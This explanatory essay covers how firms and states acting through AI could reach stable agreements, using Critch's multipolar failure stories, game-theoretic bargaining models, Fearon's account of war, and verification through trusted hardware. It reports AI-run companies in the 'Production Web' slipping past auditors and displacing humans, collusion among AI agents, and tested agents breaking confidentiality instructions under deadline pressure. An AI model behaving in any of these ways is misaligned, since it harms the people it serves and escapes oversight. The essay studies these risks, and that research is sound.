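# How AI-equipped firms and states could reach stable cooperation, and whether they can do so before advanced AI arrives

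## The problem and the terms needed to state it

The bargaining, cooperation and mutual-governance problem is how firms and states that act through AI systems could find agreements that all of them prefer to racing or fighting, and then keep those agreements. It differs from the better-known problem of getting an AI system to do what its owner wants, because even if every owner has a loyal and capable system, the owners may still end up in a situation that none of them wanted.

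The AI researcher Andrew Critch illustrated this in 2021 with companies that have automated chief executives. At first, a board meets regularly with its AI system and corrects decisions that drift from what the board wants. But companies that hold fewer of these meetings move faster, so the board tells the system to act more and more without consulting it. The system may well warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Other boards reason the same way, and each wishes the others would stop. An agreement among the companies to keep the meetings would help, but neither the boards nor their AI systems manage to reach one. Critch pointed to antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, as one obstacle.

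Real companies came close to this position in September 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk all said within days of one another that AI development needs to slow down. Each company could in theory have slowed its own models at any time, but the proposals depended on collaboration and to some extent on regulation, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but he looked to coordination among the leading companies, with help from governments, to limit the rate of progress. Days later a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating to slow AI down, as Scripps News reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The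 incentive is much the same as in Critch's example, although people still run these companies and the dispute was over the speed of development, whereas Critch's boards were deciding how closely to watch an automated manager.

### The Production Web

The boards are part of a longer story, the "Production Web", which Critch told in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing software firms sell assistants that study a company's cash flows and communications and recommend decisions. Managers discover that the software can manage their staff directly. Companies that automate less fall behind, and the most automated ones, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities, begin to trade mainly with each other. They sell people many cheap goods. Because the companies have stopped using banks, auditors can no longer follow their transactions,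 and because their prices are low, nobody can show a court that they have harmed consumers. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, they depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot stop them from depleting farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen.

Critch then retells the story with its parts rearranged, and the ending hardly changes. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate to keep pace and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules boom, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance. In the fastest version, software organisations that trade in a digital currency drive most of the change in little more than a year.

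The versions share a "robust agent-agnostic process", Critch's term for a process that tends to run its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different moments, and it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. In the Production Web, competitive pressure keeps the process going. Companies that automate less lose business to those that automate more, so if one company declines the next step, another takes it. Repairing one AI system or closing one company therefore changes little. Critch thinks two kinds of remedy are arguably both necessary: giving every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside, and reducing the competitive pressure through more cooperative ways of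 interacting.

States face a version of the same problem. In a story that Critch calls "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's arsenals, and each has promised to answer an attack with annihilation. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. The outcome is the same whether software launches the weapons or officers launch them based on the software's output. More reliable detectors would make such an accident rarer, but each country would still rely on threats to deter the other.

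These stories don't show how likely such outcomes are. The Production Web is also an imperfect illustration of the problem, because the companies' true objectives in it are opaque by-products of training, so some of the damage comes from AI systems whose goals differ from their owners'. The example of the boards illustrates the problem more clearly, because the systems follow instructions and the harm comes from the instructions that competition leads the boards to give.

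### How the problem got its name

In the discussion that followed the essay, Critch called the problem facing AI-equipped companies and countries the "bargaining/cooperation/mutual-governance problem." He argued that an additional researcher would do more good working on it than on making AI systems do what companies want, because large technology companies will try to do that anyway.

Research on the subject predates the phrase. Jesse Clifton's 2019 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, drew on game theory and international relations to look for ways to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), by Critch and David Krueger, analysed cases in which many people delegate to many AI systems. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Dafoe, Hughes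 and colleagues, proposed a research field around four things that cooperation needs: understanding of other agents, communication, commitment and institutions.

Two years later, in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), Critch estimated a chance of about 50 percent that interactions among AI-equipped parties would cause human extinction some years after the arrival of AI systems that each obey their makers and users. He put the chance of extinction from a single out-of-control AI system at 15 to 25 percent. He gave no calculation for either number. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes on the philosophical side of AI safety, replied by asking whether Critch had written more about the bargaining problem. Dai added that people could leave the problem to obedient AI systems only if those systems were good at such problems, which are partly philosophical.

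### Principals and their AI systems

A *principal* is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. An *aligned* AI system tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not it treats others well. Dafoe and colleagues call the relation between a principal and its system vertical and the relation among principals horizontal. Aligning each system with its principal does not settle whether the principals will cooperate. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Stefan Torges draws an analogy to the Cuban missile crisis, when the American and Soviet governments came to the brink of nuclear war even though both regarded it as a moral catastrophe.

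Critch and Krueger think the world could not avoid the horizontal problem for long by having only one principal and one system. Outsiders would want a share of control over any powerful system, and its creators might disagree over how to use it. The creators could also make money by selling copies, and rival research groups would try to reproduce what the system can do. The thesis applies most strongly to *advanced AI*, meaning AI that does nearly all expert work better than people, so that firms and states act largely through it.

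*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of failure among multiple AI systems: miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate but other people would rather they did not, as when sellers fix prices. Critch's problem is mainly one of conflict, but collusion also matters to it, because an agreement that suits every company involved may seriously harm their customers, a harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

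*Worse Together* (2026) tested current AI systems in four environments, comparing teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single coordinator serving everyone. The separate agents often did worse, though the size and even the direction of the gap varied with the model and the setting. Some of the failures occurred because agents stopped participating, left work unfinished, or never received a request. Better models may avoid these failures, so the result is only weak evidence about rivals with opposed interests. A team lead or extra guidance could recover performance in controlled settings, but rival firms and states have no team lead.

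### Two ways of missing a better outcome

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes the boards' difficulty more precisely. Suppose two firms with automated chief executives are considering two standards for board oversight. Standard A requires boards to review every large contract, and standard B requires them to review every change to the AI system's software. Firm 1 signs few large contracts and Firm 2 seldom changes its software, so Firm 1 prefers A and Firm 2 prefers B. Either firm can also sign the same standard as the other and then secretly stop the reviews. Each cell in the table below lists Firm 1's payoff and then Firm 2's, using invented numbers.

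| | Firm 2 keeps A | Firm 2 keeps B | Firm 2 drops the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 keeps A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1 keeps B** | 1, 1 | 3, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Firm 1 drops the checks** | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firms hold out for different standards, neither standard comes into force, and both firms race and get a payoff of 1 each. This is the *disagreement point*, what each party gets without an agreement. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from the disagreement point to either standard is a Pareto improvement, but moving from A to B is not, because it makes Firm 1 worse off. The *bargaining range* is the set of agreements that every party prefers to the disagreement point. Here it includes both standards and a coin toss between them, which is worth 3.5 to each firm on average. A *bargaining failure*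 is an outcome that every party likes less than some agreement they could have made. The firms fail in this sense if they end up with 1 each, which can happen in two ways.

If standard A is the only one on offer, the middle row and column of the table drop out and the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both firms know which outcome is better, but each gains by cheating whatever the other does. If the other firm keeps the standard, cheating earns 5, which is more than keeping it could earn. If the other firm cheats, cheating earns 1 and keeping the standard earns 0. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own. In the only equilibrium here, both firms drop the checks, and talking will not change that while the payoffs stay the same. The boards in Critch's example are in this position.

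If inspectors and penalties instead make cheating impossible, the last row and column of the table no longer apply. The firms are not tempted to cheat, but they still have to settle on a standard. Agreeing on either one is an equilibrium, and each firm prefers a different one. Torges illustrates this with the game Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people would rather go to any concert together than go alone but disagree about the composer. If the firms have to choose at the same moment, the game gives them no reason to expect one standard over the other. In a third equilibrium, each firm holds out for its preferred standard with probability 3/5. They then choose different standards 13 times in 25 and average 2.2 each, which is less than the 3 a firm gets when both adopt the other firm's preferred standard.

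The two failures call for different remedies. An agreement in a prisoner's dilemma needs monitoring and enforcement, because each side has an incentive to break it. Torges notes that an agreement in a pure bargaining problem largely enforces itself, because whoever breaks it loses too. Repeated play can help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that cheats can expect its rival to retaliate. In a bargaining problem, repeated play may encourage stubbornness, since a firm can accept a bad round or two in the hope of getting its own standard in all the later ones.

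Most disputes between firms or states probably involve both shared and conflicting interests. Rivals whose interests are wholly opposed have nothing to bargain about, but such rivals are rare. Dafoe and colleagues point to a catalogue of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the outcomes. In the overwhelming majority, the players have some interest in common. Chess and Go, where AI research had made some of its most famous advances, are of the rarer kind in which the players' interests are wholly opposed.

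### What a solution would have to supply

The parties first need terms that all of them prefer to no agreement. These are easy to find in the table because it lists every payoff, but real firms and states do not see one another's payoffs and may gain by misstating their own. The parties also need to divide the gains in a way that each will accept. Both firms would do better under either A or B than by racing, but they could end up with neither if they disagree over which to adopt.

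Promises must also be binding. A *credible commitment* is a promise or threat that others have good reason to believe its maker will carry out. In the full table, a bare promise to keep A is not credible, because the firm that makes it earns more by breaking it. *Verification*, the means by which one party confirms that another is keeping an agreement, has to show whether the checks really continue, and any breach must meet a response that makes it unprofitable.

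How strong must that answer be? Suppose the firms play the game again and again under standard A, and that if one of them ever drops the checks, both race from the next round on. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a firm gives to the next round's payoff relative to the present one. Firm 2 earns 3 a round by keeping the agreement. By breaking it, Firm 2 gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. It does at least as well by complying if

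$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \;\geq\; 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which works out to $\delta \geq 1/2$. Firm 1 earns 4 a round and needs only $\delta \geq 1/4$. The firm with the smaller share is thus the first to find cheating worthwhile, so a lopsided division can make an agreement fragile even after both sides have signed it.

The calculation assumes that the rival notices a violation and can still retaliate effectively. With advanced AI, either assumption could fail. A *breakout* is a secret attempt to gain a decisive lead while others keep the agreement. If it succeeds, there may be no later round in which to punish it. The *response window* is the time during which others can still respond effectively to a detected breakout, and verification is of little use if its results arrive after the window closes. Within one country, courts and regulators can do much of the work of detecting and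 punishing violations for companies. States have no common ruler, so they would need *mutual governance*, arrangements by which rivals constrain one another without a ruler.

Several researchers who replied to Critch in 2021 doubted that any of this needs separate work, because they thought aligned and sufficiently capable AI systems would foresee the danger and help their principals arrange the bargain. Critch and Krueger had already argued, more cautiously, that it is wise to study the technical side in detail before the world is unstable enough to need the answers.

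## Finding terms that both sides prefer to conflict

Fighting destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there is nearly always some settlement that both would have preferred beforehand. Yet states that carefully weigh the likely losses still go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argued that the usual explanations are incomplete. A state may have expected to gain from a war, and there may have been no world government to stop it, but neither fact explains why it didn't negotiate for much the same gain and avoid the losses. Legal scholars ask a similar question about firms that go to trial when they could settle.

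Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability 0.6, and fighting costs each side 10. Conflict is worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B, so any split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. More generally, if $p$ is A's chance of winning and $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize, the bargaining range for A's share runs from $p - c_A$ to $p + c_B$. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so a deal exists whenever fighting costs either side anything. This assumes that neither side likes risk and that they can divide the prize in any proportion.

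Fearon gives three reasons why rational parties might still fail to agree on terms they both prefer to conflict. A party may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to misrepresent it. It may be unable to commit to terms that it will later want to break. Or the prize may be indivisible, though Fearon finds this explanation less compelling than the other two.

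### Hidden strength

Suppose now that A may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.8. Fighting is worth 70 to a strong A, so it will refuse anything less. B makes a single offer, which A can take or leave. If B offers 70, A accepts whether it is strong or weak, and B keeps 30. If B offers 50, a weak A accepts and B keeps 50, but a strong A fights and leaves B with 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. Let $q$ be the probability that A is strong. The low offer is the better one for B when

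$$50(1-q) + 10q > 30,$$

that is, whenever $q$ is below one half. If B thinks there is one chance in four that A is strong, it will offer 50 and accept one chance in four of a war. When that war comes, there was a deal to be had, since any split giving A between 70 and 90 would have suited both sides better.

A strong A can't convince B just by saying it is strong, because B's belief would be worth an extra 20 to a weak A, which would therefore make the same claim. Fearon proves that in a model of this kind, announcements that carry no penalty if false do not change the risk of war, at least when the side making the demand does not choose it at random. He finds the same pattern in July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg",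 and the warning had little effect.

A signal can be more convincing if it requires a sacrifice that a weak party would be unwilling to make. States send such signals by building weapons, mobilising troops or making public threats that would embarrass a leader who backed down. Some of the most convincing signals are convincing because they carry a real risk of war.

AI makes strength easier to hide. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that a rival can use satellite images to count tanks and estimate a data centre's capacity, but can learn little from them about the algorithms running inside. Strength is even harder to judge when companies keep their best models for internal use. A bigger potential surprise can also make B more willing to risk war, because B must offer more to be sure of peace. If A's secret could raise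 its chance of winning to 0.95, B would have to offer 85 to be sure of peace, and would do better to offer 50 and risk war as long as $q$ was below about 0.64.

### Promises that a stronger party would break

War can also happen between parties that keep no secrets from each other. Suppose the present is worth 100 and the future 1,000, and the winner of a war takes whatever remains. A is growing stronger, and both sides know that B would win with probability 0.4 now but only 0.1 later. As before, each side loses 10 by fighting, so fighting now is worth 0.4 × 1,100 − 10 = 430 to B. If B keeps the peace, A can give it at most the whole 100 now. Later, A has to leave B only what B could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 × 1,000 − 10 = 90. Peace is therefore worth at most 190 to B, so B attacks. Even if B got to make the later offer and kept the whole gain from avoiding war, its total would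 be only 210.

Both sides would do better than by fighting now if A gave B 100 now and 340 later. That deal would be worth 440 to B and 660 to A, while fighting now would be worth 650 to A. But when the 340 came due, A would be stronger and could refuse to pay. If that led to a fight, A would get 890. B can see this in advance, so it can't rely on A's promise, even if A makes it sincerely.

Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is stronger, not necessarily an attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army in roughly this way. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for being left alone, but nobody could have enforced such a promise.

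Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several kinds of conflict, including preventive wars, prolonged civil wars and coups. Write $V$ for everything at stake from now on, and $M_A$ and $M_B$ for what each side can secure by fighting. In the notation of the example, peace breaks down when

$$M_A(\text{later}) - M_A(\text{now}) > V - [M_A(\text{now}) + M_B(\text{now})].$$

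The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is what the parties would save by not fighting. Here A's figure rises by 240, from 650 to 890, while the savings are only 20.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. Suppose the future's value arrives in ten instalments of 100, and the parties bargain before each one. B's chance of winning could then fall from 0.4 to 0.34, 0.27, 0.18 and finally 0.1 without B ever gaining by attacking. A would have to hand over nearly all of the first three instalments, but each drop would be small enough for A to compensate B immediately. If the whole fall came in a single step, A could not give B enough in time to make up for it.

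Advanced AI is a worry here mainly because it could shift power so sharply between countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* judges that a country that alone developed AI far beyond human ability would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage, leaving other countries unable to hold it to any earlier agreement. The essay gives no calculation for this judgement, but a rival that believed it would expect almost no chance of winning later. Fearon mentions that the rising party could transfer or limit the sources of its new strength so that its rival has less reason to attack. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century powers sometimes did this by letting rivals make compensating gains. AI developers might do the equivalent by sharing computing power or access to models.

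But such transfers can also make a settlement harder to reach. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the advantage to demand more. A firm or state that hands over chips to settle a dispute may likewise be weaker in the next one.

A first-strike advantage can also break an agreement that both sides like. In the earlier example of a prize of 100, if attacking first adds ten percentage points to either side's chance of winning, A can expect 60 from attacking. A therefore needs at least 60 to stay peaceful, and B needs at least 40. A's share in a stable split could previously be anywhere from 50 to 70, but now it must be exactly 60. With a larger advantage, no split is stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often been large enough to rule out every split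 by themselves, but thinks they narrow the range of stable splits and so make every other obstacle to agreement harder to overcome. AI that could find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons would create such an advantage.

### Prizes that cannot be shared

Some prizes, such as a throne or first place in a race between laboratories, can go to only one side. Fearon argues that the parties can usually still compromise by adding money or other issues to the bargain, taking turns, or drawing lots. Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. When states don't use these methods, Fearon thinks the obstacle is more often domestic politics than the nature of the prize.

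Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Suppose A would have a 0.6 probability of winning a war over an indivisible prize worth 100. The parties could instead hold a lottery with the same odds, which would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, 10 more than each would get from fighting. But if A loses the draw, it gets nothing, and it will start a war worth 50 to it unless something stops it. Powell compares this to two companies that would both save money by going to arbitration, which is of little use if the loser can still go to court.

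Most of the value of reaching advanced AI first can be shared, even though being first looks like an indivisible prize. If a country could guarantee its rivals a share of the wealth and promise credibly not to use its lead against them, they might be willing to let it win.

### Would better-informed advisers prevent conflict?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If he was right, AI advisers that forecast the outcome accurately should remove a common cause of war. If each side in the first example were certain of victory, each would demand at least 90 of the 100, and no split could satisfy both. An adviser that persuaded both sides to accept more accurate odds would let them see the bargaining range again.

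Fearon suspected that poor reasoning causes more disagreements about relative power than military secrets do. If secrets were the main cause, leaders who met unexpectedly firm resistance should have concluded that the other side was stronger than they had thought. He knew of no clear case of this in any international crisis. Good advisers could correct many errors of reasoning if leaders listened to them.

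But B makes no error when it offers 50 to an A that may be strong, because the low offer is its best choice given what it knows. A perfect adviser that didn't know A's secret would recommend the same offer, and A's own adviser, if aligned with A, will help keep the secret. In the shifting-power case, a better forecast causes the war. If B wrongly believed that its chance of winning would stay at 0.4, it would value peace at up to 100 + 390 = 490, more than the 430 it could get by fighting, and might well keep the peace. It attacks because it correctly expects its chance to fall to 0.1.

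Powell's historical cases support the same conclusion. British leaders in the 1930s made concessions partly because they were unsure how much Hitler wanted. As they learned more, they became convinced that no concession they could accept would satisfy him, and war became more likely. Civil wars are also hard to explain by ignorance. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 39 lasted at least ten years. After the first few years, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do.

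Two advisers might also disagree. Torges points out that separately developed AI systems may start from different assumptions about how other parties behave, and that no rule of rationality determines which assumptions are correct. The differences could come from accidents of training. One system might then make a threat that it considers credible but the other takes for a bluff. Some uncertainty may also be impossible to remove. *War Is in the Error Term*, a 1999 article by the political scientist Erik Gartzke, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining why a particular crisis ended in war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

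### Revealing a secret without giving it away

If A's hidden strength is the problem, A could try to prove it, but revealing a strength can reduce it, even if A is honest. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, and historians mostly agree that it would have compromised if Russia had. But explaining the plan to the Russians might have ruined it.

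A third-party inspector could help by studying everything A has and telling B only whether A is strong or weak. Both sides would have to trust the inspector to keep the rest secret and to report truthfully, which is difficult when the stakes are as high as war.

A mediator who cannot check what the parties say faces a harder limit. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and it isn't certain that they should trade, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without money from outside. The money is needed because, under a procedure that tried to secure all those trades, at least one side would otherwise gain by exaggerating.

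A small example shows why the gains from trade can be too small to keep both sides honest. A firm may license a technique to a rival. Licensing it costs the seller 0 or 80, and it is worth 20 or 100 to the buyer, with each possibility equally likely. Trade is worthwhile unless the cost is 80 and the value is 20, and it creates an average gain of 35. A buyer who values the technique at 100 could claim to value it at 20 and still get it half the time, at a price of no more than 20, gaining at least 40 on average. A procedure that gives this buyer no reason to lie must therefore let the buyer gain at least 40 on average. By the same reasoning, it must let a seller whose cost is 0 gain at least 40. Each of these cases occurs half the time, so the procedure has to pay out at least 40 on average from a gain of only 35. It can block some worthwhile trades, or an outsider can cover the difference.

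The theorem no longer applies if the parties can verify the facts. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) studies what AI systems could achieve if they could prove private facts to each other and make that proof conditional. Ordinarily, the option to prove strength is usually enough to reveal who is strong, because strong parties come forward and everyone assumes that the silent ones are weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example where this fails. A country would like inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover which of its two sites is vulnerable. Its rival would launch a sneak attack if it knew which site that was, but won't risk one while it has to guess. A strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two may go to war.

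DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side hand its decisions to a program that can examine the other side's program. A program reveals its owner's secret only if the other program will reveal its own and keep to the agreed outcome, which here includes leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. They prove that any feasible outcome can then be reached in some equilibrium, provided that each party, given what it knows about itself, gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it. These outcomes include efficient ones that Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out when nobody can check the facts.

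Two such programs could wait for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability $\varepsilon$, using a shared source of randomness so that they all do this at the same time. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{-2} - 1$ times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2 percent of it when $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent.

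The practical difficulties are larger. A party has to show that the program it reveals really governs its behaviour, and the program itself may give away the secret. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing source code may be impractical and that the parties' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton accept that today's institutions and AI systems cannot meet their assumptions. They suggest a sealed computing environment in which copies of the AI systems inspect each other and report only what their programs permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the environment deletes everything inside.

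Hardware of roughly this kind exists. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter, and it can prove to outsiders which software it is running. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, work out how it could help an inventor who has to show an idea to sell it but fears the buyer will take it without paying. The inventor's AI agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent inside the protected environment. If both agents accept a price, the hardware releases the idea and the payment. If either refuses, it deletes the session. In a dispute over strength, a similar system could read A's secret plans and release only an estimate of A's chance of winning.

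How large a secret could such a system protect? Stephenson and colleagues consider splitting the secret among several hardware providers, so that $k$ of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach has probability $p$ of being detected and the penalty is $C$, the arrangement is safe for secrets worth up to

$$\frac{k\,[1-(1-p)^k]}{(1-p)^k}\,C.$$

With three providers, a 50% chance of detecting each breach and a penalty of 10, the limit on the secret's value is 210. That may be enough for a commercial invention. But a secret that could decide a contest over advanced AI might be worth more than any penalty a hardware company could pay, and a government might order the company to hand it over.

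The hardware has weaknesses of its own. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), which explores uses for AI agents that can prove they have forgotten what they saw, notes that researchers have extracted secrets from protected environments by measuring a processor's memory timing and its pattern of memory use. On Nvidia's Hopper chips, the protection reduces speed by no more than 7 percent, so the slowdown is a smaller obstacle than security.

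The agents may also reveal confidential information. In one of the tasks in *Trilemma* (2026), 41 of 135 AI agents disclosed a private preference about a colleague despite instructions to keep personal information confidential. The researchers read the reasoning of 38 of these 41 agents and found that all 38 had disclosed it under procedural pressure, such as an approaching deadline or a direct yes-or-no question. Both are common in negotiations. Letting the hardware release one number in a fixed format would be safer than letting the agents converse with anyone outside.

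Truthful disclosures can mislead when the party making them chooses what to disclose. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a party that publicly commits to one test, then privately runs others and shows only the results it likes. If the party could gain from this and its audience is sufficiently unsure how many extra tests it can run, it is less persuasive than if it could bind itself to the single test. An AI company that wanted rivals to believe its capability tests would therefore do well to let them see every test it ran. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives a related example, in which a player truthfully commits to a later move to lead a cautious opponent to take a different path, raising the player's own payoff from 2 to 3.

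*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* acknowledges that disclosure could also make a country more alarmed by a rival's AI programme and more inclined to attack. In the example of shifting power, even a perfectly secure and honest report that B's chance of winning would soon fall to 0.1 would give B a reason to fight. A would also have to give B a binding guarantee about how it would use its new strength.

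## Agreeing how to divide the gains

In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, any split that gave A between 50 and 70 was better for both sides than a fight. They still have to agree on how to divide the 20 between those limits. If A refuses anything below 65 and B refuses to let A have more than 55, they fight, even though both know that any split in that range would be better for them.

The obvious answer is to share the saving equally, which gives A 60 and B 40. This works well when the parties are dividing money and every extra unit is worth the same to each of them. But firms and states also divide computing power, votes and access to technology, which may be worth far more to one side than to the other. In those cases, several reasonable ways to be fair lead to different splits.

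### Four rules and one example

Suppose A and B are dividing time on a shared computing cluster. A values a share $x$ at $x$. B values the rest at $\sqrt{1-x}$, so B's first hours are worth more to it than its later ones. Without an agreement (the disagreement point), both get zero. The table compares four rules from bargaining theory with an equal split of the hours. In the table, $u$ is a side's payoff from the agreement and $d$ is its payoff at the disagreement point.

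| Rule | What it selects | A's share | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The highest total, $u_A + u_B$ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Nash | The highest product of gains, $(u_A - d_A)(u_B - d_B)$ | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | The same fraction, for each side, of the most it could gain | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Egalitarian | Equal gains, as large as possible | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
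| Equal shares | The same number of hours each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.707 |

A side's maximum gain is what it would gain if the other side received only its disagreement payoff. In this example, the maximum gain is 1 for both sides, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules give the same division.

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash derived his rule from four conditions, or axioms. No other agreement should be better for both sides. If the two sides' positions are interchangeable, they should get the same payoff. The agreement shouldn't depend on the units used to measure either side's payoffs. And if some options disappear but the chosen agreement is still available, the sides should keep it.

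Only the product rule meets all four conditions. To prove this, payoffs can be measured so that disagreement gives each side 0 and the agreement with the highest product gives each side 1. No available agreement can then have a total above 2, because some lottery between it and the first agreement would have a higher product. If imaginary options are added to make the set symmetrical, with no total above 2, symmetry and efficiency require the agreement that gives each side 1. By the last condition, removing the imaginary options doesn't change that choice.

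That last condition is the disputed one. Suppose a law forbids A from holding more than two thirds of the cluster. The Nash rule still gives A two thirds, which is now the most it could have. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) showed that a different set of four conditions leads to a different unique rule, under which the law would reduce A's share from 0.618 to 0.48. Kıbrıs (2008), in the survey *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that this set keeps Nash's first three conditions and replaces the fourth. The new condition requires that a side never lose when more agreements become possible, provided that the other side's best possible outcome stays the same.

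The Nash rule can violate this. Suppose two laboratories, A and B, can get 0.75 each from a joint project, or choose any deal on the straight lines between that point and the deals that give one of them 1 and the other nothing. The Nash rule gives each 0.75. A new technique then lets B get up to $1 - 0.3u$ when A gets $u$, where $u$ is still at most 1. B can now get at least as much as before whatever A gets, but the Nash rule gives A 1 and cuts B's payoff from 0.75 to 0.70. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each about 0.77.

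The egalitarian and utilitarian rules have a different weakness, because both compare one side's payoffs directly with the other's. In the cluster example, measuring B's payoffs in units half as large doubles every number for B but doesn't change its preferences. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky splits stay the same, but A's egalitarian share rises from 0.618 to 0.828 and its utilitarian share falls from 0.75 to 0. To use the egalitarian or utilitarian rule, the two sides need a common scale for their interests, which rivals may find as hard to agree on as the split itself.

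### When each side applies a different rule

If A insists on the Nash split and B on equal shares, their demands add up to 0.667 + 0.5 = 1.167. There is only one unit to divide, so both get nothing, although each applied a defensible rule. A side might stick to its demand even if it gets nothing, because a reputation for refusing unfair offers protects it from exploitation. Torges suggests that AI systems could learn to refuse such offers in training or by imitating people.

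Game theory offers one reason to expect less trouble. Suppose the sides take turns proposing a split and every delay makes the deal slightly less valuable. As Kıbrıs explains, this game has only one equilibrium that doesn't rely on empty threats, and its outcome approaches the Nash split as both sides become more patient. Two rational AI systems might therefore reach 0.667 without discussing fairness. But the result assumes that offers follow a fixed order and that neither side can commit in advance to rejecting anything below some amount. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) allows such commitments and does not assume that the parties will end up in an equilibrium. In that model, bargaining fails if, for example, one side commits to demanding 50 percent and the other to demanding 70 percent.

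In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of failure in small learning agents. They call it *normative disagreement*, meaning that the agents follow different principles for choosing among agreements that would benefit both. One of their games is a repeated, lopsided version of the concert game Bach or Stravinsky. Going to the first concert together is worth 4 to one player and 1 to the other, going to the second together is worth 2 to each, and going separately is worth nothing. The first concert gives the highest total payoff, the second is best for the worse-off player, and a coin toss between them gives the highest product of the players' expected payoffs.

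The researchers trained pairs of agents separately and then made agents from different pairs play each other. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the new partners typically cooperated. In games with several ways to cooperate, agents did slightly worse with a new partner trained on the same rule for judging outcomes, and much worse with one trained on a different rule. In one of these games, agents collected coins on a grid, and a score of 1 meant the best outcome under at least one of the rules, while 0 meant complete failure. Two separately trained agents that both maximised the total scored 0.82. When such an agent met one that also penalised inequality, the score was 0.12. Agents in this game sometimes mistook the other's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it.

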